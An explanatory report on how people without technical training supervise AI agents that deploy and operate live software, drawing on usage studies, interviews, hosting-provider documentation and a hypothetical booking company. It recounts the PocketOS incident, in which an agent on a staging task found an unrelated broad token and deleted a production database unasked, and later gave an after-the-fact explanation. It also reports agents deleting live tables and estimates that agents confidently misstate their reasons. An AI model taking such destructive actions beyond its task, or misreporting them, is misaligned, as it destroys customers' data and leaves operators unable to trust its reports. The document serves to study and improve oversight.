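# Non-expert operators supervising AI agents that run production systems

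## What it means to run a production system through an AI agent

A production system is the live software, database and servers that customers depend on, for example to book a haircut or pay an invoice online. Trained programmers used to write the software, and trained operations engineers put it on servers, monitored it and repaired it when it broke. Founders and small teams now give much of that work to AI agents. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by running commands, editing files and calling other services in a loop. The operator is the person or small team that puts the agent to work on a system and is responsible for supervising it.

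Supervision usually assumes some understanding of the work, but a non-expert operator cannot judge without help whether an agent's technical action is safe or correct. They may know their customers, prices and legal duties very well. But if the agent proposes a database command, they cannot tell whether it will repair a fault or delete a year of orders.

### The parts of the system

A hypothetical three-person company has an online booking service that takes 40 bookings a day. None of the three has worked as a programmer. An AI agent built the service and now runs it, and one of the founders gives the agent its tasks.

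The service's code contains the instructions for showing customers the free times, accepting bookings and sending confirmations. Deployment puts a new version of the code onto the servers, the computers that answer customers' requests. The company rents all its servers from a hosting provider, which also runs the database that holds the bookings, with names, times and payments. If a new version of the code turns out badly, the agent can restore the old one or write another, but nobody can recreate lost bookings, because the information in them came from customers.

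The software also needs secrets, the passwords and keys it uses to reach the database, the payment company and the email service. An access token is a secret string that lets whoever holds it act on an account. Its scope, the set of actions it allows, varies widely. At the hosting provider Railway, a token can cover a single project or everything in the customer's account, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a statement the company published in April 2026 after an agent deleted the production database of its customer PocketOS.

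A backup is a copy of the database from an earlier moment. If the booking company makes one every night, last night's copy lacks every change made since, and restoring it at closing time would erase up to 40 bookings.

Careful teams keep a second copy of the whole system, called staging, where they try out changes before they reach customers. Its database can hold made-up bookings, so if an agent empties it, the company loses an hour or two setting it up again. Staging is useful because it closely resembles production, but this is also a hazard because the same command works on both, and sometimes only a name or an address in the command determines which one it affects. Abdelwahab wrote that people know "staging" and "production" mean different things even where the hosting provider's interface treats them alike, while an agent often has no such understanding or has a wrong one.

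### How an agent acts on the system

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an engineer at OpenAI, describes the loop in Codex, the company's coding agent. The program around the model first assembles a text, called the prompt, from the operator's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model then either writes a final message to the operator or requests a tool call, such as a command to run. If it requests a command, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a final message.

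The model acts on a server only indirectly. It produces text, and the program around it turns some of that text into actions, using whatever access is available on the operator's machine.

Suppose the founder of the booking company types that customers have stopped getting their confirmation emails. The model requests the server's log, a running record of events, which shows that the email service is rejecting a password. The model finds the setting that holds the password, replaces it, deploys the service again, and sends a test email. The founder then gets a message that confirmations are working. The founder has written one sentence and read one, while the model has taken five actions, two of which changed the live system.

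Real sessions follow a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. Each prompt set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, and what counts as done) but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. These percentages are approximate because a model classified the decisions by reading transcripts. Still, the agent made most of the execution decisions, which are the ones a non-expert operator cannot judge.

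An agent can have the same access as its operator. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code can run any command that the operator could run from the same terminal. This includes commands that change a remote server if the machine holds the right token. Some hosting providers also supply their own agents. Railway's documentation describes one that can create services, connect databases, read logs and troubleshoot a failed deployment.

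Two kinds of safeguard are common. With a permission prompt, the agent asks the operator to approve a single action before taking it. Claude Code also has an auto mode, in which a classifier (a second, automatic check) decides whether each action may run, instead of the operator. Recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in this mode, so a newcomer who changes no settings will see few permission prompts.

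Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, and the operator can restore the file from that snapshot. Anthropic warns that the program cannot take such snapshots of databases, deployments or other remote systems. An operator who has learned from weeks of building on their own computer that every change can be undone can no longer rely on that when the agent changes a remote system.

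### From vibe coding to live operation

Many non-experts come to operate production systems through vibe coding, which means building software by describing what they want to an AI and accepting its code without reviewing it. The programmer Andrej Karpathy coined the term in a February 2025 post. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, reprints the post in full. Karpathy wrote that he accepted every change without reading it and pasted error messages back to the model without comment. He thought this was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

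People have since used the term "vibe coding" more loosely. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 266 academic and practitioner sources and uses two definitions. In the broader one, a person states their intent mainly in ordinary language and a model writes and revises the code. The stricter one adds Karpathy's habits of reading little or none of the code and accepting it mainly based on how the program behaves. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Vibe coding* allows only the strict sense and excludes any code that a human has reviewed. Fowler's site uses a separate name, agentic programming, for when a programmer lets the model write all the code but still cares about the code.

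The strict sense is the one that matters for supervision. An experienced programmer who vibe codes has chosen not to read the code and can start reading it when the stakes rise, but the founder of the booking company would learn little from doing so.

The tools do not force a pause between building a program and releasing it to customers. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026), a guide for doctors who want to make their own software, rates browser-based app builders as the easiest kind for beginners, and these builders also handle deployment, hosting and the database. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) points out that non-experts can now deploy an application without fully understanding how it works, so decisions that affect its security may go unaudited.

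The next step is to let the agent run what it has built. Vercel, another hosting provider, announced in June 2026 that coding agents triggered more than half of all deployments to its servers, up from less than 3% six months earlier. In Anthropic's data, too, sessions spent mainly on operating software (deploying, configuring, monitoring) rose from 14% to 21% of the total in seven months. Neither figure separates non-experts from professional teams, who also deploy through agents, and Vercel's figure doesn't measure how often a person looked at the change first. Research lags behind the practice. Siddeeq and colleagues found that their sources reported prototyping more often than production use, and they list production use among the topics that still need study.

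### Why production is less forgiving

Suppose the agent makes a time zone error and the booking service shows every free slot an hour late. If the founder notices this in a draft, getting it corrected takes ten minutes. But once the new version is in production, customers begin booking the wrong times, and by evening the database may hold 40 wrong bookings, all confirmed by email. Correcting the code prevents new errors but doesn't fix the existing bookings, so someone also has to write to the customers.

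That founder at least has a chance of seeing the fault, but other faults do not show on the screen. *ProdPilot* (2026), a paper on preparing vibe-coded projects for deployment, reports that when weaknesses in such software surface, they tend to reach users before a reviewer. Doron Grinstein, chief executive of the infrastructure company Control Plane, gives an example in a September 2026 essay for the CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source software for running servers. In 2025 researchers found more than 170 applications, built with the app builder Lovable, whose databases lacked the rule that limits each user to their own records. The applications worked, but anyone who requested other people's data could read it.

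Grinstein sells infrastructure and has an interest in finding the usual kind inadequate, but his account of the word "production" is useful. To an operations engineer, it means a set of testable claims: how fast the system responds at its busiest, whether anyone has rehearsed a breakdown, and how quickly a bad deployment can be reversed. To an agent, he writes, production is a web address that returns a success code. A non-expert operator who opens the site and sees it load has checked only that it responds, and still doesn't know whether the engineer's claims hold.

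The most serious errors are destructive actions, which delete or overwrite data or services and may be impossible to undo. Hosting providers can limit the harm from some of them with a soft delete, which takes effect only after a waiting period. At Railway, the operator has 48 hours to notice the deletion and reverse it.

### Who the operators are

According to Railway's April 2026 statement, most of its customers used to be engineers. Abdelwahab wrote that many people now deploy software on the platform through an agent, and that their experience varies far more than Railway had planned for. Railway had designed the platform on the assumption that anyone who sent a valid command knew what it would do.

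A few weeks later, a second Railway employee, De Arkland, described two groups of newcomers in *Less Dashboards. More Robots. Railway, for Agents*. Some are building their first application and have never had to think about servers, networks or storage. Others no longer care about such things and expect the agent to work them out. The newcomers' requests range from deploying an app to repairing a broken service "without mistakes pls". Someone in the second group may be able to check the agent's work but choose not to, while a first-time builder lacks the skill to do so and needs some substitute for it.

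Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026) reports that 80% of the people building on its platform describe their roles as non-technical, and that founders, designers and salespeople are the fastest-growing groups. More than half of those who answered a survey in May 2026 were building a business, and users build inventory systems, online shops and personnel software, among other things. These are a vendor's figures about its own success. They include people who make websites that could be down for a day without much harm, and they do not show how many users run a system that customers depend on. Still, they suggest that the booking company is not unusual.

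Non-expert operators bring knowledge of the problem. The builders Grinstein describes understand what the market needs but not how the system works internally. He considers it a gain that an operations manager or a salesperson no longer has to pass an idea through several people before it reaches an engineer. However, those people also used to catch mistakes.

### The operator's tasks

In an established software company several people share the supervision of a live system, with code reviews and automatic checks between them. At the booking company it all falls to one founder, who has to do the following, roughly in this order:

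1. Grant access, which means deciding which accounts, tokens and databases the agent can reach, and whether it can touch production at all or only staging.
2. Instruct the agent: say what is wanted, and also what must not happen along the way.
3. Approve or refuse the actions for which the agent asks permission, and interrupt it when something looks wrong. In auto mode most of this passes to the classifier.
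4. Check the result. The agent's closing message is a claim about the system, and the founder needs some way of finding out whether it is true.
5. Restore what is lost, from a backup or within the waiting period of a soft delete.
6. Answer for losses to the customers whose bookings have vanished, and settle with the hosting provider and the vendor who bears the cost. A vendor is a company that supplies the model or the agent product.
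7. Report the failure to the vendor, in enough detail that the company can find out what its product did.

A lack of expertise affects each task differently. The founder can say that no booking may ever disappear, but may not know that the token on their laptop permits deleting bookings. The early tasks also affect the later ones. If the token reaches only staging, a wrong approval does little harm, and if nobody has set up a backup, there may be nothing to restore. The last two tasks are also connected. A vendor that blames a loss on the customer's carelessness has less reason to ask what its own product contributed, and a founder who accepts the blame may never send the report.

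## How much the operator's expertise matters

Suppose the booking company's agent reports that it has made the calendar faster by deleting 300 duplicate bookings. Someone who knows the business will ask whether any of them were real, such as two haircuts that a mother booked under her name for the same hour, one for herself and one for her son. A programmer can read the rule the agent used to identify duplicates. An operations engineer will ask whether the command ran on the live database, whether last night's backup still has the deleted records, and how to restore them without erasing today's bookings.

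Judging one message can take knowledge of the business problem, coding, and running live systems. People often have one of these without the others. The founder knows the business better than any engineer the company could hire, but can't read the rule or find the backup. Many good programmers have never restored a database.

Most research on AI agents does not distinguish between these kinds of expertise, but Sarkar and Drosos (2025) separate some of them in *Vibe coding: programming through conversation with artificial intelligence*. They analysed about 8.5 hours of video of people thinking aloud while they built software this way. Besides programming skill, these people used knowledge of AI models (what a model tends to get wrong, how much text it can take in at once) and a product manager's knowledge of how to turn a goal into features. Sarkar and Drosos concluded that vibe coding still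 needs programming expertise but uses it differently, for instance to scan new code quickly or to decide when to take over by hand. One developer repaired a failed database connection by editing a settings file directly. Everyone in the videos could program, so the study did not include anyone who could not take over.

### Anthropic's measurements

The largest body of evidence on expertise comes from Anthropic's study of some 400,000 Claude Code sessions run by about 235,000 people. A model read each transcript and rated the person's apparent expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely the person gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they tended to correct the agent or the agent tended to correct them.

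The rating depends on the person's expertise in the task, not their profession. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they tell the agent exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce, and then catch the case it gets wrong at the end of the month. A senior engineer asking their first question about an unfamiliar language counts as a beginner.

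Another classifier judged from the transcript whether each session achieved its aim, because Anthropic could not ask the users themselves. The strictest measure, verified success, also requires at least one hard sign of success, such as passing tests, a commit (a saved set of changes to the code) that matches the work, or explicit confirmation by the user. Anthropic left out the roughly 8% of sessions that had no clear goal. It then compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, and separated people in software jobs from everyone else, so the results should not simply reflect experts choosing different tasks.

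| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% |
| Verified success, sessions that hit trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| At least partial success, sessions that hit trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned, sessions that hit trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, with much less between intermediate and expert. Agents also did more per prompt for operators with more expertise, typically about five actions for a novice and about twelve for an expert. People with more expertise therefore left the agent alone for longer and still got better results.

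The figures on abandonment matter most for live systems. Anthropic counts a troubled session as abandoned if it failed and produced no code. Someone who gives up on a prototype loses only some time. But a session that writes no code may still have changed a server's settings or stopped halfway through a change to the database, and a novice who abandons it would have trouble finding out. Such cases may be getting more common, since operating work makes up a growing share of the sessions.

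### The case for optimism

Anthropic also inferred people's occupations from the transcripts in about 70% of the sessions. Among sessions that added or changed at least one line of code, people in software-related occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, and everyone else 29%. The rates for at least partial success were 89% and 88%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of the software group, and managers did slightly better than the software group. Anthropic concludes that domain expertise matters more than coding ability, and that working knowledge of the domain brings most of the benefit.

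That would be very good news for the booking company, whose founder has far more than a working grasp of bookings. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes someone in a similar position, a primary school teacher who wrote a specification for an app to manage school trips, had Google's tool build it, tested it and got its bugs corrected, all without expert help. The tool still made significant mistakes. The teacher, who is one of the paper's authors, also had experience directing AI, since she had already taken a course and built more than 20 smaller things with it. This is a single case, but it is plausible, because a teacher would probably notice a child missing from a list sooner than an engineer would.

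Professional developers' opinions support the same reading. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, surveyed 99 experienced developers about which tasks suit agents. Fifteen said agents were unsuitable for business logic and other work that requires domain knowledge, and only two said they were suitable. If agents are weakest there, an operator who knows the business supplies the knowledge they lack.

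### Where the success figures fall short

Anthropic says it could not measure real-world outcomes, including whether anyone later used the code from a session. This is a large gap for supervision because a failure may not show until after the session ends. The session in which the agent deleted 300 bookings would look like a success that evening, and the mother whose son lost his appointment would not complain until Saturday.

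Evidence of success is also weaker when it comes from a non-expert. A passing test shows only that the software does what the test checks, and the agent may have written the test. The founder can truthfully confirm that the calendar loads faster without knowing what the agent deleted, and a vendor that counts such confirmations as successes will draw the wrong conclusion from them. Anthropic itself suspects that managers did well partly because they are more willing to say they got what they asked for.

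A commit shows only that someone kept the code. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to have them logged. They define vibe coding as a session in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, whether or not a person read it. The share of such sessions rose from under 20% in February 2026 to more than 50% in the latest months. Users committed 65% of the lines the agent wrote in vibe-coding sessions, compared with 56% in sessions where person and agent both contributed. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher figure could reflect better work by the agent or less scrutiny by the user. Less scrutiny is at least a credible explanation, because a scanning tool found roughly three times as many security faults per line in the vibe-coded work.

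Another difficulty is that the expertise rating mixes business knowledge with technical skill. The accountant in Anthropic's example is an expert in accounting, but its sample session for the "expert" level shows deep knowledge of the code and its technical environment. The steep gain from novice to intermediate might therefore come from either. The rating may also be partly circular, because it comes from the same transcript as the outcome. If a session goes badly and the agent keeps having to correct the person, the person will look less expert.

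Occupation is an imperfect measure of expertise, because a manager may have spent ten years as a programmer. The close result between occupations also comes from sessions that produced code, so it excludes those that only restarted a server or changed a database. Such sessions count towards the overall verified success rates, 30% for software occupations and 26% for the rest, but Anthropic gives no separate result for operating work.

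Even perfectly measured success rates by occupation would not show how bad the failures are, which is what a supervisor worries about most. Suppose, for illustration, that one session in 1,000 destroys customer data. Preventing all of these losses would raise the success rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point, too little to notice on a chart. But a company that runs five sessions a day would expect such a loss about every 200 days. People in two occupations with the same success rate could differ greatly in how often they stop a session that would destroy data.

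### How experienced developers supervise

Studies that observed or interviewed people give a better idea of what expertise is for. Between August and October 2025, Huang and colleagues observed 13 professional developers working with agents, each with at least three years' experience. All 13 kept control of the software's design, its implementation or both. The nine who let the agent write code within their own field reviewed every change it made. Two developers had plans of more than 70 steps but let the agent carry out no more than six at a time. In the study's survey, 65 of the 99 respondents said their existing expertise was critical to using agents well.

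Three developers working on unfamiliar tasks behaved differently. They let the agent drive the implementation and did not necessarily read the code, but they watched its decisions closely and sceptically. Two rejected extra software packages the agent tried to install, and one used a debugger, a tool for stepping through a running program, to track down a fault. They did not know the particular technology but had a general sense of where things go wrong, which expertise in a field outside software, such as hairdressing, is less likely to provide.

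The same developers were wary of handing over work that the booking company's founder delegates every day. Eight survey responses named deployment infrastructure as unsuitable for agents, and three named it as suitable. Eight named high-stakes or privacy-sensitive tasks as unsuitable, and none named them as suitable. These are small numbers from people who mostly like AI tools, and they describe the agents of 2025. Practice has changed since then, as Vercel's count of deployments by agents shows. Huang and colleagues accept that better agents may change which tasks are suitable and reduce the need to read every line, but they expect production software to still need human supervision.

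Professionals are not always careful supervisors. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also work. These developers put effort into setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent and reviewing its output, but they rarely watched it while it worked. To save time in review, they treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done and passing tests as a guarantee that the code was right. When they lacked the knowledge to judge something, they tended to trust the agent. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

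An expert working outside their own field uses much the same shortcuts as a non-expert. However, the developer who shipped the Go feature could still recognise the general structure of a program and can return to a familiar language, while the founder is outside their own field whenever the agent works on the system. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect people with less expertise to find oversight harder than their participants did, but they did not interview any such people.

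*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 54 non-developers, 54 novice developers and 54 professionals, all of whom vibe code. The groups had nearly the same opinion of the code and tended to agree that it is useful for quick prototypes but often flawed. Non-developers were more likely than professionals to ask the AI for another attempt instead of debugging, and to give up because they could not understand the code. About 45% of the professionals said they always check code before using it, and the only respondents who admitted to never checking were non-developers.

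The differences were modest, and on some questions, such as trusting code one does not fully understand, the groups did not differ significantly. When Fawzy and colleagues controlled for how much and how long people had vibe coded, and how much they coded without AI, group no longer predicted behaviour. People who coded more without AI checked more often and relied less on asking the AI again. This is a correlation in self-reported data, but it suggests that people learn to check by coding without AI, which almost half of the non-developers never do.

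### When the operator never had the skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about chemical and other process plants, where automatic controllers had replaced manual control. She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator has to monitor the automatic system and, when it fails, take over or call someone more experienced.

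Taking over a process is hard because operators usually have to do it when the process is already behaving strangely. They then need more skill than usual but have had little practice, and manual skills fade without use. People learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing the results, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching without practice would be remembered.

A person monitoring an automated plant has to know what correct behaviour looks like. And if a computer runs the plant because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear on what grounds a human should overrule its decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She suspected that the first automated plants got by because their monitors were former manual operators still "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have.

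The developers in Huang's study resemble those former manual operators, and the booking company's founder belongs to the later generation. Bainbridge's point about losing skills does not apply to the founder, who has no technical skill to lose, but the point about monitoring applies more strongly. A plant operator whose skills have faded once knew what a healthy process looked like, while the founder never learned this. Months of trouble-free running will not teach it, because the agent makes most of the execution decisions and the founder sees only the results. As the agent becomes more reliable, the founder also has fewer problems to deal with. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training for this reason.

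Unlike a 1983 controller, a coding agent can look for the cause of a fault, explain it in ordinary language and attempt the repair, so the founder often doesn't need to take over by hand. This may be one reason non-programmers do as well as they do in Anthropic's data. But the founder then depends on the agent's account being right, even when the agent caused the damage. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues estimated, from impression rather than measurement, that agents give wrong reasons for their actions perhaps 10% of the time, and do so confidently. The founder usually can't check the agent's account the way an experienced developer can.

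Bainbridge's remedies are also easier to apply to a booking service than to an aircraft. Where a shutdown is simple and cheap, she recommended making it automatic, so nobody has to diagnose the fault under pressure. Taking a booking page offline for an hour annoys some customers, but it prevents new wrong bookings while someone finds out what happened. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until it is beyond control. An agent that patches over one error after another could also hide a growing problem from a founder who sees only that the site still works.

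A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found the problems Bainbridge described still present in three fields that depend on technology, although the machines had become faster and more reliable. It also found a new problem in cloud computing, where computing power had become so cheap that developers could bypass their company's procedures and end up with less dependable systems. The booking company has such procedures only if the founder or a supplier has set some up.

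The founder's most dangerous gap is therefore probably in operating knowledge. An agent can write the code, and the founder may notice visible faults when using the service. But someone has to know which database is live, whether a usable backup exists and how to stop the service. A founder could learn these things far faster than programming. If the pattern in Anthropic's data also holds for operating knowledge, the first steps beyond novice would bring most of the benefit, but none of these studies measured operating knowledge separately.

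## Deciding what the agent can reach

The founder of the booking company decides what the agent can reach before giving it any work, often without noticing. Signing in to the hosting provider on the laptop where the agent runs can give the agent access to that account, and saving a password in a file can give it access to whatever the password protects.

### How an agent gets its access

The founder signs in to the company's account at its hosting provider through a browser. Programs instead use an API, an interface for sending the provider requests, such as to deploy a new version or delete a database. A program attaches a token to each request to show that it is authorized. The provider checks that the token is valid and that its scope covers the request, but not who sent the request or why. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway's API handled the PocketOS agent's request just as it would one from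 an ordinary deployment script.

An agent on the founder's laptop runs with the founder's own access, so it can use the founder's signed-in session. It can also read a token saved in a file, even one unrelated to its task. If it can read the service's settings, it may find the database password there and connect to the database directly.

Hosting providers use this because it keeps setup short. Railway advertises a single command that installs its tools for an agent, and in the sample session the agent then reports that it is "signed in as you". Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026) announced a command that connects agents to the company's tools through the login already on the machine. A founder who follows these instructions never separately decides what the agent can access.

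Railway also lets a company limit which projects each person can open, and it applies the same limits to the agent tools that person signs in to. But workspace administrators can open every project, and in a three-person company the person who instructs the agent is probably an administrator.

Separate environments help only if the credentials are separate too. If the agent can find a token that also works on production, it can change the live database while working on a staging task.

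### Railway's four levels of access

Railway's *Public API*, the company's documentation for programmers who use its service, describes three kinds of token and a fourth means of access, OAuth. OAuth is a standard way to give an application limited access through a consent screen in the browser. In Railway's terms, a workspace holds a team's projects.

| Level | What it reaches | At the booking company |
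|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can access, in every workspace | Live bookings, staging and the founder's private projects |
| Workspace token | Everything in one workspace | Live bookings and staging |
| Project token | One environment in one project | Either staging or production |
| OAuth | What the user grants on the consent screen | Only the projects the founder selects |

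With OAuth, the application requests viewer, member or admin access and receives an access token that expires after an hour. Railway explains in its notes on consent that the application can also request permission to renew the token without another sign-in.

Railway's three kinds of token differ in where they work. Railway lists no token that can read data but not delete it, or change a web address but not touch a database. Some other providers also set limits by action. Northflank's *Delete volume* lists a separate permission for deleting a volume, the disk-like storage that holds a database. Customers creating a token for one of Cloudflare's services can choose read or write access and add an expiry date.

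Choosing a narrow token can also cause trouble. In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, a Railway customer, jjao, asked for help with a token that kept failing. According to the reply, the job needed an account token, and jjao had been using a workspace token. jjao had not known the two were different. Another customer, pascal, found that a project token could not make some requests even about a service inside its own project.

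If an access token has too few permissions, the agent hits an error at once, and the quickest fix is a broader token. Excess permissions don't cause errors, so a non-expert who judges by whether things work will tend to end up with the broadest token available.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, is not an obvious example of a non-expert operator. He had written rules for his agent and created the token himself, and Clauday's unsigned summary, *Cursor + Opus 4.6 wiped a production database in 9 seconds*, calls him a senior developer.

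Crane described the deletion a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On the afternoon of Friday, 24 April 2026, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment. The agent hit a credential mismatch, a problem with its login details, and tried to solve it by deleting a volume at Railway, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

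To do so the agent needed a token, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach the service. The agent used it in a single request, and nine seconds later the production database was gone. Railway did not require confirmation. It stored its backups of the volume with the volume, so they were lost too, leaving Crane with a three-month-old copy.

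Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. Crane wrote that more than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. On Saturday morning people came to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails, while PocketOS ran on the old copy.

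Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes this as a 30-hour outage. Crane wrote, however, that 30 hours had passed since the deletion, and by then his customers were working again, with large gaps in their data. Leib (2026) reported for ABC News, in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, that the missing data came back on Sunday.

Abdelwahab gave Railway's account on Tuesday. He confirmed that the agent had found a token on the user's machine and identified it as an account token, the broadest kind. Railway's browser dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the agent had used an older part of the API that deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since removed this difference.

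Abdelwahab also described the backups differently. He said the request had made them look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, including those who never set up backups. Railway restored the database from copies it still held, which Cooper told ABC News took 30 minutes once his team had connected with Crane. That leaves most of the two days unexplained, since Crane says Cooper had already replied to his first message on X.

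The two companies also disagreed about tokens. Crane was right that Railway did not limit which actions a token allowed, but he went too far when he wrote that every Railway token had full power and that customers had waited years for narrower ones. Railway's instructions already distinguished project tokens from account tokens in January 2026.

A narrower token might not have saved the database. In *AI Can't Be Accountable, So We Must Be*, genxjamerican (2026) suggested replacing the account token with a workspace token or a project token for staging. But Crane needed the token to manage the web addresses of his services, and for the live service that would have required a token for production, where the database was.

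When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* points out that an explanation produced afterwards may not reflect what caused the action. Still, the mistake is easy to imagine, because the request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits.

ServiceNow, which sells software for controlling agents, had Crane show his files on screen. It reports that he had not kept the token in a secrets manager, a program that stores credentials and releases them only when needed, and that nothing at the infrastructure level separated staging from production. According to Clauday's summary, PocketOS kept its staging and production keys separate. Both reports could be true, because one forgotten account token gives access to both environments even if the other keys are kept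 separate.

Critics on social media said PocketOS had given the agent too much access. According to Information Age, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it". For an operator deciding what to leave on a laptop, access the agent can find is in practice the same as access it was given.

### What Crane would have needed to know

Railway had published most of the facts that Crane was missing. A November 2025 version of Railway's *Use the Public API* already stated that if a user created a token without choosing a team, the token would reach all of that user's resources. But Crane says he saw no such warning when he created his token. Abdelwahab conceded that the process did not make it obvious which scope to pick, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

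Railway gave its customers two different impressions of whether a deleted volume could be recovered. In an earlier post, Abdelwahab had promoted the 48-hour grace period for volumes as protection against this kind of accident. But Railway's API documentation, *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, described deleting a volume as permanent in a version from ten days before the PocketOS incident. An employee had explained the difference that month to another customer who had lost a volume, in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026). Someone who had undone a deletion in the dashboard had good reason to expect that deletions made elsewhere could be undone too.

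The documentation also included the rule about backups, in a list of caveats at the end of Railway's *Backups*: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Crane had not known this. By August 2026, Railway was explaining more fully in its database guide that volume backups protect against mistakes in the data but not against deletion of the volume. It recommended separate exports of the database to protect against deletion.

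Crane would have had to search his own files to learn that the token was still in one the agent could open, since Railway could not have told him. An operator can ask the agent to search for files that contain tokens and list those files without printing the tokens.

A non-expert would have had an even harder time than Crane, because these warnings help only readers who already know what a token or a volume is. It may be easier to ask the provider's support staff two questions in ordinary language: what is the worst thing someone could do with this key, and which copies would still exist if the database disappeared tonight?

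### When the agent can do more than its task requires

*The Vulnerability With No CVE*, a position paper by Salomon, Shaked and Noga (August 2026), distinguishes an agent's mandate from its effective authority. The mandate is what the agent is supposed to do, judging by the operator's instructions, the company's rules and any approved exceptions. Effective authority is what the agent can cause with its tools, credentials and connections, excluding whatever the controls reliably block.

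The evidence may support an agent's mandate to take a particular action, contradict it or leave the question open. Salomon and colleagues would have someone review the open cases instead of counting them as violations. On this view, an agent that is able to delete a database is not necessarily authorised to do so for a particular task.

They propose that companies record a gap between mandate and authority as a vulnerability when four conditions hold:

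1. The arrangement lasts beyond a single session.
2. It applies to a kind of task that the company expects the agent to do.
3. The agent can cause a serious effect.
4. That effect goes beyond the mandate, lacks a required check beforehand, or leaves too little evidence to establish what happened.

The CVE in the title is a public identifier for a flaw in a particular product, and the manufacturer can usually fix such a flaw with an update. The gap that Salomon and colleagues describe can exist even when every part works as documented. PocketOS comes close to this, because Railway had documented the reach of the account token, the permanent deletion and the loss of backups. The danger came from combining these with an agent that could open the file containing the token.

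In one anonymised case, three developers on the same team had turned off the permission prompts for individual commands because the interruptions slowed them down. Their machines also held credentials for production databases. While helping to find faults, two of the agents deleted tables from live databases. In both cases the developer had recently created the table as temporary working space, and a review found the deletions authorised and harmless. But nothing in this setup would have stopped an agent from deleting a table of customer records in the same way.

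Salomon and colleagues do not present the case as evidence of how common such arrangements are. The records behind it are confidential, so outsiders cannot check them, and the authors work for Bluebear Security, which sells protection for coding agents. The case illustrates why months without an accident are weak evidence that an arrangement is safe. The booking company's agent might never have tried to delete anything important, although it could have done so all along.

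The case also suggests that forbidding one command is a weak fix, because the credentials that let an agent delete a table might also let it change the payment settings. For the three developers, Salomon and colleagues recommend read-only access to production by default, wider access only when a task needs it, and further authorisation before any change to the structure of a live database. Someone should then test each machine to confirm that the database blocks such a change or at least requires approval.

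Their process assigns separate owners to the platform, the logins and the database. At the booking company, the founder owns all three, so the simplest arrangement that reduces the agent's authority is likely to be best.

### The choices open to a non-expert

Keeping the agent out of production altogether requires the least technical judgement. The agent works only on staging, and the founder releases each new version, which takes some time. The agent also can no longer read the live logs, so if customers stop getting their confirmation emails, the founder has to find the error messages and copy them to the agent. A fault that appears only with real bookings will be harder to find.

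Telling the agent to work on staging is not enough, since the PocketOS agent was doing just that. The agent has to run somewhere that holds none of the founder's logins or saved tokens, such as a spare computer or a rented machine. In September 2026, Railway made isolated machines for agents available to all its customers, with Claude Code and Codex already installed (*Changelog #0308*, 2026). Customers can also connect such a machine to the private network where their services and databases run, but connecting it to a production network removes much of the protection.

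Even an agent completely isolated from production can still affect the database through the code it writes. Once the founder deploys that code, it runs with the booking service's own database password, and a new version may include commands that restructure the database. Isolation would have prevented a deletion like the one at PocketOS, but a bad release could still do damage.

Read-only access lets the agent investigate live faults without changing anything. The founder then makes the repair or gives the agent separate permission to make it. Read-only access does not protect private information, though. *Access control for AI agents on Rails* (2026), by the software consultancy Evil Martians, describes an AI assistant that had read-only access to an application's database and could still return peer review scores. At the booking company, the agent could read customers' names, appointments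 and payments.

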